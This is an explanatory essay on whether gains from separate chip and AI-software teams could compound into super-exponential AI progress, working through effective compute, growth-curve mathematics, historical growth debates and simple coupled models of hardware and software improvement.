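# Whether separating hardware and software engineering can produce super-exponential AI progress

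## Hardware, software and how AI progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves through better computer chips and better software, which mostly come from different specialists. Chip engineers increase the amount of computation that a dollar buys, while AI researchers and programmers increase the performance that a system gets from each unit of computation. The question is whether gains from two such teams can compound to produce super-exponential growth, in which the percentage rate of AI progress keeps rising without limit. The teams could consist of people, AI systems that do the same jobs, or both.

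AI forecasts often assume a steady rate of growth, so they depend heavily on whether that rate will change. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing resources behind AI have recently grown roughly tenfold a year, after adjusting for better software. Ten more years at that pace would multiply those resources by ten billion. That figure is too low if the rate rises, with the gap widening every year, and far too high if the rate falls because new ideas run short.

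The pace also determines how long society has to react. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider an AI-driven acceleration that would compress years of advances into months or less. They note that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute the vaccines, while viruses spread on their own. They focus on software because developers can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Their analysis therefore leaves open how much chips would add to the acceleration.

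### Who does the work

Hardware engineers work on several layers of the machine. Chip architects decide how a processor arranges its arithmetic circuits and how data moves between them. Process engineers develop the manufacturing steps that print those circuits onto silicon, and try to fit more transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) into the same area. Other engineers design memory that delivers data faster, so the processor spends less time waiting for it. Networking specialists connect thousands of chips so they can train a single AI system together.

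Different companies do these jobs, often on different continents. NVIDIA, in California, designs AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them, using machines that ASML builds in the Netherlands. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 76,800 computer hardware engineers in the United States in 2024, of whom 21% worked in the manufacture of semiconductors and other components, 17% in research and development firms and 16% in computer systems design. The count includes many engineers who don't work on AI chips, and it excludes engineers in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

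Software work focuses on the model, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the system performs well. Some researchers look for training algorithms that reach the same performance with less computation. Others collect, clean or generate data. Post-training is a further round of training that turns a general model into one that follows instructions, reasons through problems or uses tools. Specialists in inference, the running of a trained model, reduce the computation each answer needs or find ways to use more of it on hard questions. Many of these people work at AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others work at universities. Chan and colleagues even count better research management as a software advance, so the category covers nearly everything that improves AI without new hardware.

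Hardware engineers often work with software developers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and companies frequently develop a mobile phone's hardware and software at the same time. In AI, someone has to write the low-level programs that adapt a model's arithmetic to a particular chip, and whether that work counts as hardware or software engineering is partly a matter of taste.

### Better chips and more chips

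A company can get more computation by designing a better chip or by making more copies of the chip it has. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls the first chip technology and the second chip production. Chip technology covers the research and design work at firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML that yields better chips without adding factories. Chip production covers everything from mining the raw materials to operating the factories, known as fabs, including building them and supplying them with machines and power.

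Only chip technology is a research field in the relevant sense, where one team's ideas might help another team have ideas. It also moves faster than fab construction. Forethought estimates that a new design takes many months to reach customers in quantity, while a new fab takes years. The two overlap a little, because a glut of fabs lowers chip prices, which gives buyers more computation per dollar without any new ideas.

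Forethought uses the term "AI-technology" intelligence explosion for the case in which AI takes over research in both software and chip technology while people continue to build the factories. It roughly estimates a 75% chance that progress would then accelerate if regulation and other human obstacles did not interfere, compared with 50% for software alone. These estimates are judgments based on little data, but they show why adding a second field might matter.

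### Effective compute

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Hardware efficiency, H, is the amount of computation that a dollar of spending on chips provides. Algorithmic efficiency, S, is the amount of AI performance that software gets from a fixed amount of computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same division, with "hardware price performance" as its name for H. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by S, and since physical computation equals spending times H:

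$$\text{effective compute} = \text{spending} \times H \times S$$

Suppose a developer's budget buys 100 units of computation. New chips then deliver twice as much computation per dollar, so the same budget buys 200 units. Meanwhile, the software team finds a training method that reaches the old performance with a third of the computation. The 200 units are now equivalent to 600 under the old method, six times what the developer started with.

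Hardware and software gains multiply because a software improvement applies to every unit of computation, including those the hardware team has just added. The chips alone add 100 units and the software alone adds 200, so summing the gains would give a total of 400. The actual total is 200 higher because the new software also runs on the new chips.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimates how much effective compute grew between 2012 and 2018. The physical computation used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold, while the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, fell 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Effective compute compares the computation used to train a 2018 model with the computation needed to match it by enlarging a 2012 model, using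 more data but no better methods. OpenAI, where both researchers worked, compared this to inflation, since a unit of computation was worth more in 2019 than in 2012, much as dollars of different years differ in value. Hernandez and Brown called the effective compute part of their paper speculative, and the 25-fold figure comes from a single task.

Very little of the 300,000-fold increase came from better chips. Moore's law, the old trend of transistor counts per chip doubling about every two years, accounts for a factor of only 11 over the slightly longer period from 2012 to 2019. Developers got the rest by spending more and running more chips in parallel. Genewein and colleagues also separate out spending for the past decade, with yearly factors of about 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms. These multiply to 11.25, which they round down to ten.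 With constant spending, the yearly factor is 4.5. The question about two engineering teams concerns the 4.5, because a bigger budget is not an improvement in either field. When spending is constant, effective compute is proportional to H × S.

The product of H and S is useful for bookkeeping, but the two are less independent than the formula suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some software innovations save far more computation in large training runs than in small ones. If so, cheaper chips can raise the measured value of S without any new software ideas, because developers train bigger models. A rise in both quantities therefore may not mean that one team has helped the other. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) describes its own division of efficiency into hardware, software and other factors as only heuristic,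 since the factors interact strongly.

Data is also hard to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as a third input to progress, alongside compute and algorithms, whereas Chan and colleagues and Forethought count improvements in data as software. Here, those improvements count towards S.

Effective compute is also not the same as ability. Hernandez and Brown measured the decline in the compute needed for something AI could already do. They thought that the first appearance of a new ability probably represented more progress than the later reductions in compute, but their method did not capture it. Genewein and colleagues leave open how ability responds to effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, what AI can do might grow exponentially or only linearly. A proof that H × S grows super-exponentially would therefore not establish how quickly AI becomes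 more capable.

### Research labour from people and from machines

Hardware and software engineering both depend on research labour, which includes thinking up improvements, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. Until recently, people did almost all of this work. AI systems running on chips can do it too, which is why the question goes beyond ordinary industrial progress.

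In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) reframed this conclusion as a quantitative question, asking how large the return is when an AI uses its improvements to make further improvements. Good's argument does not separate hardware from software, since designing machines involves both.

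What changes when AI does the research is that the size of the workforce depends on the research itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the relation that recent models use. The amount of AI labour, L, equals the computation available for research multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. With a constant budget for chips, and a constant share of them at work on research, that becomes

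$$L \propto H \times S$$

This is the same product as before, so the sixfold gain in the earlier example would turn 1,000 AI researchers into 6,000 at no extra cost, provided that the software improves efficiency as much in running a model as in training one. The two gains can differ, but they were close in OpenAI's 2020 figures for image classifiers, where efficiency doubled every 16 months in training and every 15 months in running, though this is based on very few data points.

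Human research teams cannot grow like this. Chan and colleagues write that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. They estimate that if AI could do all AI research, efficiency gains even at today's pace would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The automated workforce would also start large. If AI systems had an expert's research skill and cost about as much to run as current systems, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

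These headcounts are based on the assumption that more researchers can make up for less talent. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds it implausible that, as the standard models imply, some number of first-year computer science students could together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, meaning research output per unit of computation on tasks that AI can already perform, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Efficiency gains have an effect like adding automated researchers, but they don't help with the tasks that still need a person, and those tasks eventually limit progress. Ord similarly argues that a model in which only efficiency grows describes a "labour explosion" rather than the intelligence explosion Good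 wrote about. But Ord also regards such a model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent as well as more efficient.

### Three claims about two fields

People who expect hardware and software together to produce runaway progress may mean any of three claims, and the evidence for these claims differs greatly.

One claim is that the growth rates of the two fields add. This follows from multiplying hardware (H) by software (S). If H doubles every two years and S doubles every year, then H × S doubles three times in two years, or once every eight months. Progress is faster than in either field alone, but the sum of two steady rates is also steady, so adding them does not produce super-exponential growth.

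A stronger claim is that each field speeds up the other. Cheaper computation lets software researchers run more experiments, and better software can help engineers design chips. Where AI supplies the labour, a gain in either field enlarges the workforce available to both. The growth rate of S would then depend on the level of H, and the growth rate of H on the level of S. The size of this effect is an empirical question, and even a real effect could produce only a temporary burst of faster growth or a single step up to a faster steady rate.

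Super-exponential growth requires each round of improvement to raise the growth rate again, even as good ideas become harder to find, chips run short and new designs take months to reach the data centre. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research fields that raise one another's productivity, in an economy where higher output also funds more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive only if these feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to new ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to recent AI trends, complete automation of software research and just 5% automation in other sectors were enough for explosive growth, with the curve reaching infinity within six years.

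## What super-exponential growth means

A quantity grows super-exponentially if its percentage growth rate eventually rises above any fixed level, such as 10% or 1,000% a year, and stays above it. Even a quantity that grows a thousandfold every year is only growing exponentially, because its growth rate stays constant.

In the formulas below, A is the growing quantity, which could be H, S, their product or a measure of AI capability. A increases at a speed of dA/dt, and its growth rate is that speed divided by A.

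### Four patterns of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year (dA/dt = k, where k is a constant). The growth rate, k/A, falls as A grows because the same addition is a smaller share of the total.

Exponential growth has a constant percentage growth rate (dA/dt = kA), so its doubling time is also constant. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018), a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that pays 1% interest. The balance takes about 70 years to double and another 70 to double again.

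In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The rule dA/dt = kA log A produces this pattern because it makes the growth rate proportional to log A. Each doubling of A therefore adds the same amount to the growth rate.

In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth (dA/dt = kA²), the percentage growth rate is proportional to A. Whenever A doubles, this rate doubles, and the next doubling takes half as long. A therefore reaches infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

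The table follows four quantities that all start at 2 and all grow by 20% in the first year.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 | infinite |
| 10 | 6.0 | 12.4 | about 1,290 | – |

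By the sixth year, the linear quantity grows by 10%, the exponential one by 20%, and the double-exponential one by 80%. The double-exponential and hyperbolic columns, though, are almost identical for the first three years.

### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

Economists often model growth with the formula dA/dt = kA^p, where the exponent p determines how A grows. If p is 0, growth is linear. If p is ½, A grows with the square of time, and if p is 1, growth is exponential. Any p above 1, even 1.001, produces a singularity. Every super-exponential curve in this family therefore has a singularity, but super-exponential curves outside it need not.

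Ord shows that they don't, using the equation dA/dt = A log A. Its solution is double-exponential growth, which overtakes every exponential but has a finite value at every date. To tell the two cases apart, write f(A) for the speed of growth at level A. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the date at which A would become infinite:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

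If the total is finite, there is a singularity. For A² it is finite, and for A log A it is not.

The doubling times in the table show why. The hyperbolic quantity takes 3 years to go from 2 to 4, 1.5 years to reach 8, and 0.75 years to reach 16. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds 6 years. The double-exponential quantity takes about 3.0, 1.7, 1.2 and 0.96 years over its first four doublings. These times also shrink towards zero, but only about as fast as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The sum of that series grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long.

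Although replacing log A with its square is enough to bring the singularity back, Ord thinks A log A could describe a real process. For example, A could be the number of AI researchers, with each one's contribution proportional to log A because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. Their combined contribution is then A log A. According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured the same formula in 2003 because he thought a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge. Ord expects super-exponential growth to normally take this intermediate form if the generation time, the time for one trip round the feedback loop, cannot shrink to zero.

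Ord gives a simpler example in which the growth rate is 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would be super-exponential, but A would still be finite in every month.

Even when a model contains a singularity, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite. The singularity marks a date by which the model must have stopped working. Before then, the curve might still describe growth over many orders of magnitude better than an exponential would.

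### Multiplying two steady trends

Suppose hardware efficiency grows exponentially at rate a, algorithmic efficiency grows exponentially at rate b, and neither rate depends on what the other team achieves. Then:

$$H \times S = H_0e^{at} \times S_0e^{bt} = H_0S_0\,e^{(a+b)t}$$

H₀ and S₀ are the starting values. The product is another exponential, with the constant growth rate a + b.

If hardware efficiency (H) doubles every two years and algorithmic efficiency (S) doubles every eight months, then in two years H doubles once and S doubles three times. Their product therefore doubles four times, or once every six months. It quadruples every year and grows about a millionfold in ten years.

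The growth rate of a product equals the sum of its factors' growth rates, even if those rates vary over time. The sum can rise without limit only if at least one of the rates does. For example, by Genewein and colleagues' estimates, H × S could never grow more than 4.5-fold in a year if neither field progressed faster than it has recently. Super-exponential growth requires something that keeps raising the growth rate in at least one field, and the obvious candidate is progress in the other.

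This argument also assumes a steady exponential trend in each field. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity across countries and periods rises by constant amounts instead of constant percentages. They studied whole economies, so the result may not apply to chips or AI software. If H and S did each grow linearly, their product would grow with the square of time, and its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

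### When a faster trend takes over

Adding two exponential trends, unlike multiplying them, makes the growth rate rise, but only for a while. Suppose people produce 99 units of research a year and AI produces 1, with human output growing by 10% a year and AI output doubling each year. Total output grows by about 11% in the first year, because AI produces so little of it. Growth reaches 25% in the sixth year, 82% in the eleventh, when AI already does most of the research, and 99% in the sixteenth.

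Neither trend has accelerated. The growth rate of the total is an average of the two rates, weighted by each trend's share, and it rises as the faster trend's share increases. It can never pass 100%, the rate at which AI output grows. Someone who saw only the first ten years would see growth speed up every year and might wrongly conclude that it would keep doing so.

Ord expects something similar in AI research, though for a different reason. As AI takes over the work, the feedback loop speeds up from a human pace to a machine pace, and the growth rate rises to a much higher level. Once the loop can't get any faster, growth becomes exponential again, at the higher rate, and later it levels off as AI runs out of room to improve. Ord calls the rise super-exponential in shape, but it doesn't meet the definition above because the growth rate stops rising.

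A temporary rise could still matter a great deal. Ord points out that even a fixed tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress at the human pace every year.

### Chess and the choice of measure

Whether growth counts as super-exponential can also depend on the measure. In a second post for Princeton CITP, Felten used computer chess to argue that exponential inputs needn't produce exponential results. Over more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the Elo ratings of chess programs, the standard measure of playing skill, rose in almost a straight line. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win 64% of the available points.

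Felten suggested that designing machines might be like playing chess. If machine intelligence improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, it grows roughly as T log T over a time T. That is only slightly faster than linear growth, so Good's intelligence explosion would not happen.

Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Ord makes a similar point, describing Elo as the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to a 64% score, or odds of 64 to 36, so gaining 100 points multiplies strength by about 1.78. Felten put the historical gain at about 50 points a year, which is linear in Elo but exponential in strength, with strength growing 33% a year and doubling about every 2.4 years.

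In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted the mathematics but still thought Elo was the more natural scale. Chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. This is a fair reason to think Elo matches how people judge chess skill, but much weaker evidence about machine design, where the important question is how much a better AI speeds up work on the next one.

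Whether Felten's own model counts as super-exponential also depends on the choice of scale. Growth of T log T is nearly linear, but exponentiating it to convert Elo into playing strength gives T^T, which overtakes every exponential. A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, because the logarithm of A becomes infinite on a certain date if and only if A does. Ord therefore thinks the test for a singularity depends less on the measure than the test for super-exponential growth does.

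Other changes of measure can make a singularity disappear. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%. Perfect reliability would be an achievement, but it is physically possible. Ord gives a similar warning about the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, uses to measure how long a task AI can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, but it might still lack other abilities.

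The choice of scale is less of a problem for H and S than for ability, because doubling H or S has a concrete meaning, at least on a fixed task. If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as Elo ratings roughly did, even double-exponential growth in H × S would make ability grow only exponentially.

### Historical examples

Felten also doubted that super-exponential growth happens, writing that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows that way over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that almost every measure of human output has grown super-exponentially over the long run. He wrote that the world's population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%.

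The long-run record shows large increases in growth rates, but researchers disagree about their shape. In a 2020 analysis for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a model to the world economy's total output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but is also subject to random shocks. Its median forecast is that output becomes infinite in 2047. However, growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicted from earlier history, and growth since 1990 has been slower than predicted.

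*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models a similar history as a sum of exponentials, in which farming overtook hunting and industry later overtook farming. The economy's doubling time falls from about 230,000 years in the hunting era to 860 years under farming and 15 years under industry. Hanson's sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. On this view, the growth rate rose when a faster trend took over and was steady for long periods in between.

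The early data may be too poor to decide the matter. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces one influential set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel found very little support for steady acceleration before the Industrial Revolution, and thought a one-off jump in growth fitted at least as well. Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were very noisy, but replied that a series of exponentials needs more adjustable parameters than a single accelerating curve and is a poor fit to the more reliable data since 1500. He did see a case for a jump when people took up farming. If total food is the sum of what people forage and what they farm, growth speeds up once the farmed part becomes large.

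Felten's "virtually nothing" looks too strong, since the growth rate rises many times over in both accounts of economic history. But neither shows that it can rise without limit, and Christiano told Felten that it can't. Christiano thought the open question was whether economic growth could reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would call a singularity anyway, before technology or resources ran out.

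### What a finite record can show

Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither prove nor rule out a singularity. The integral for t* depends on how fast A grows at every level up to infinity, but any data set covers only part of that range. Growth that looks explosive now may slow down at a higher level, and growth that looks unpromising may later speed up enough to produce a singularity. Evidence that growth is speeding up more than in proportion to A still supports an explosion, but Ord considers it limited, especially because measurements of AI ability are noisy and the outcome can depend on tiny differences.

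Long records of computing progress have this problem. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six measures of data storage, data transmission and calculating speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They rejected a constant exponential trend in all six cases because doubling times had shrunk. But they could not tell whether a hyperbola, a double exponential or two ordinary exponentials with a break between them fit best, because these curves nearly coincide over the period with data and then diverge widely, much as the last two columns of the table do after year 3.

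In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a famous forecast of a singularity. They fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of the world's population over about 2,000 years, and the curve became infinite on 13 November 2026. They didn't mean the forecast literally. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the economist Javier Birchenall says that they mistook a temporary demographic change for a universal law. But according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the curve was closer to the truth in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and the population began to fall behind it only around 1993. The population's growth rate had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1%.

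## How two specialised teams could speed each other up

The argument that two specialised teams could produce runaway progress has four premises:

1. People who specialise in chips or in AI software make faster progress than people who try to do both.
2. Gains in hardware efficiency (H) and algorithmic efficiency (S) multiply.
3. Each team uses what the other produces. AI researchers run experiments on the new chips, and chip engineers design with the help of the new AI.
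4. A gain in either field therefore raises the growth rate of the other.

If all this is true and nothing gets in the way, a gain in H speeds up S, the faster gains in S speed up H, and the growth rate of H × S keeps rising.

Specialisation is hard to avoid in large technical projects. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) quotes Anders Sandberg, who studied future technologies at Oxford, arguing that as knowledge grows, people find it harder to keep an overview, so a project may need specialists in many areas. Sandberg was explaining why a small group will struggle to get far ahead of everyone else, not how specialisation could speed up progress. Such a group lacks some of the necessary experts, and if it hires them it is no longer small.

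There is also good support for the claim that gains multiply, both within each field and between them. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec gives three examples. A better sorting algorithm might do the same job with half the computation. A simpler processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a new type of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together, these would make a computer eight times as effective. Moravec warns that real innovations often make older ones obsolete or dilute their effect, so the gains don't always multiply this neatly.

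Hardware and software engineering clearly use each other's products. In Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), Ray Kurzweil points out that engineers designed the first computers on paper, but now use computers to work out many details of the next generation's design. According to Yudkowsky, the largest of Intel's Core i7 processors had over two billion transistors by 2013, too many for people to design without computers. Ord suggests that AI could go further by developing new tools and processes for making chips and finding better designs for existing ones.

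The fourth premise is much harder to establish, because using a product in research on its successor may hardly speed up that research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, an early office photocopier, which technically started a feedback loop because it was useful to people developing better photocopiers. The loop died out almost at once. Chan and colleagues accept that older technologies had feedback loops too, including chips that run better chip-design tools. They think AI may be different because it can replace researchers in a growing share of their work, so each improvement speeds up more of the process.

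Among older writers on this subject, Kurzweil comes closest to making the whole argument. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he wrote that independent innovations multiply each other's effect and that more powerful computers help people design the next ones faster. He expected the singularity to come from the "interplay" of many technological revolutions, not from computing alone. But his reasoning does not require separate teams.

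### The one-off gain from dividing the work

Dividing researchers between two fields can speed up progress even if neither field helps the other. Researchers working on the same problems sometimes duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect and model the rate of progress as proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many people.

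Suppose N researchers in a single field produce a growth rate of cN^λ, where c is a constant. If half of them move to another field that is equally productive, each field grows at c(N/2)^λ. Since the growth rate of H × S is the sum of the two fields' rates, the total is

$$2c\left(\frac{N}{2}\right)^{\lambda} = 2^{1-\lambda}\,cN^{\lambda}$$

When λ is 0.5, the split multiplies the growth rate by about 1.41, so a workforce that would have achieved 20% growth a year in one field achieves about 28% a year when divided between two. If λ is 1, researchers never get in each other's way, so the split gains nothing.

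The split raises the growth rate only once, to 28% a year, and the rate then stays there. Splitting the workforce among four equally productive fields would double the original rate, and sixteen fields would quadruple it, so growth could keep accelerating this way only with an endless supply of new fields. Similarly, any extra skill that people gain by specialising raises c, perhaps by a lot, but c has to keep rising for growth to be super-exponential.

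The AI industry has already separated hardware from software engineering. NVIDIA's chip designers and OpenAI's researchers are different people, so today's growth rates include most of any speedup from the split.

### Computers that improve computers

The idea that progress in computing could feed on itself is much older than today's AI industry. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff worked out what would happen if human-level machines joined the researchers who make computers better. The computing power that a dollar bought was then doubling about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the pace of this improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. With c for the size of that community and H for computing power per dollar, the equations are:

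$$\frac{dc}{dt} = RH \qquad\qquad \frac{dH}{dt} = AcH$$

R is the amount spent each year on machine researchers, and A is set so that the human community alone (c = 1) doubles H every four years. As H rises, the same budget buys more machine researchers, which makes H rise faster. Once there are as many machine researchers as human ones, H doubles every two years.

In this model, c always reaches infinity in a finite time. If R is 1, meaning that one year's spending at the starting price buys as many machine researchers as there are human ones, the singularity comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the singularity by only 17 years because falling prices eventually make up for the smaller budget.

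Solomonoff estimated that hardware for 10,000 human-level machines would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the singularity in about 11 years. He didn't believe in a literal infinity, but he thought the research community could well grow a hundredfold in that time. He considered the critical assumption to be that the cost of computation would keep falling exponentially.

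Software never improves in Solomonoff's equations. Each machine remains as capable as a human researcher, and all the acceleration comes from buying more machines. One field of engineering is therefore enough to produce a singularity if its products can do the research in that field.

Yudkowsky gives a version in which the researchers run on the chips they design. If chip speed doubles in 18 months, the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5. The total time for all the doublings approaches 36 months. He didn't expect real progress to follow this curve, but did expect faster engineers to produce a faster Moore's law. He once asked Kurzweil why a graph of future computing power continued the old trend even after computers were a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil's impromptu answer seemed to be that chips might become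 harder to improve at the same rate as machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls this kind of process a "speed explosion". He distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, in which better designers produce even better ones. Either could happen without the other, but Chalmers thinks they work particularly well together. In his example, a machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first generation takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. After ten generations and just under four years, the machines are 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent. Speed and intelligence both become infinite at four years.

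Speed corresponds roughly to hardware and intelligence to software, although better software can also make a machine faster. In Chalmers's example, gains in speed accelerate gains in intelligence, but not the reverse. Speed would become infinite on the same date even if intelligence stayed the same. Without the gains in speed, intelligence would grow exponentially but slowly, by 10% every two years. Intelligence would contribute to the acceleration only if smarter machines finished the next design in less working time, and in the example every design takes two years of working time.

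### Four ways to connect two fields

Four simple models show how much the connection between the teams matters. In each model, H and S start at 1 and new ideas never get harder to find. For the numerical comparison, the constants a, b and k are all 0.5 a year, so each field initially grows at a rate that would add 65% if sustained for a year.

If the fields are independent, each grows in proportion to its own level:

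$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH \qquad\qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = bS$$

These are the two steady trends from earlier, so H × S grows exponentially at the rate a + b.

Now suppose each team's progress depends entirely on the other team, with the amount it adds each year proportional to the other field's level:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aS \qquad\qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = bH$$

Differentiating the equation for H and substituting the one for S gives d²H/dt² = abH, so in the long run both fields grow exponentially at the rate √(ab). If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, that rate is 0.3 a year. The teams help each other continuously, but the growth rate doesn't keep rising, because each unit of one field adds a fixed amount of progress per year to the other. As H grows, a given addition becomes a smaller percentage of it.

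The feedback still makes a large difference, since H would grow only linearly if S stood still. *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates this with bonds. A bondholder who spends the interest earns the same amount every year, but reinvesting it makes the earnings grow exponentially. Feedback among any number of fields also gives exponential growth. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes economic models in which many industries supply one another in fixed proportions. If they reinvest all their output, the economy settles into exponential growth at a single rate, given by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links between industries.

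In the model with one-way help, better chips raise the percentage growth rate of software, but better software does nothing for chips:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH \qquad\qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = bHS$$

H grows exponentially, and the growth rate of S, which is bH, grows exponentially with it. The result is double-exponential growth in S:

$$S = \exp\left[\frac{b}{a}\left(e^{at}-1\right)\right]$$

Kurzweil used essentially these equations in 2001. He began by assuming that computing power is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. This produces an ordinary exponential. But the record Kurzweil had compiled, from 49 machines built over the twentieth century, seemed to show computing power per dollar doubling every three years at first and every year by the end. To get this acceleration, he added spending on computers,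 which grows exponentially by itself and multiplies the rate at which knowledge accumulates. Spending therefore plays the part of H. (The solution Kurzweil printed has a growth rate that rises only in a straight line, but his equations do produce a double exponential.)

Sandberg objected that Kurzweil gave no reason why spending should grow at a fixed rate regardless of how much people know. If greater knowledge made the economy richer, spending would rise faster. Sandberg thought any such feedback would produce a singularity, but a weak enough effect, such as one proportional to the logarithm of knowledge, would leave the growth double-exponential.

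Mutual help completes the loop. Each field's percentage growth rate is now proportional to the level of the other:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = kHS \qquad\qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = kHS$$

H and S start equal and gain equal amounts, so they stay equal. S can therefore be replaced by H, which gives dH/dt = kH² and the solution

$$H = S = \frac{1}{1-kt}$$

This becomes infinite when t reaches 1/k, which is two years if k is 0.5 per year. *Why AI may not foom* describes a similar pair of equations for an AI's cognitive ability and its "metaknowledge", or knowledge about how to improve. It reports sudden, extremely sharp take-offs when various constants were tried, but argues that there is a decent chance of smooth exponential or slower growth.

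The table gives H × S in each model.

| Year | Independent fields | Each adds to the other | One-way help | Mutual help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 16.0 |
| 1.9 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 12.6 | 400 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 15.2 | infinite |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6 | about 4,400 | – |

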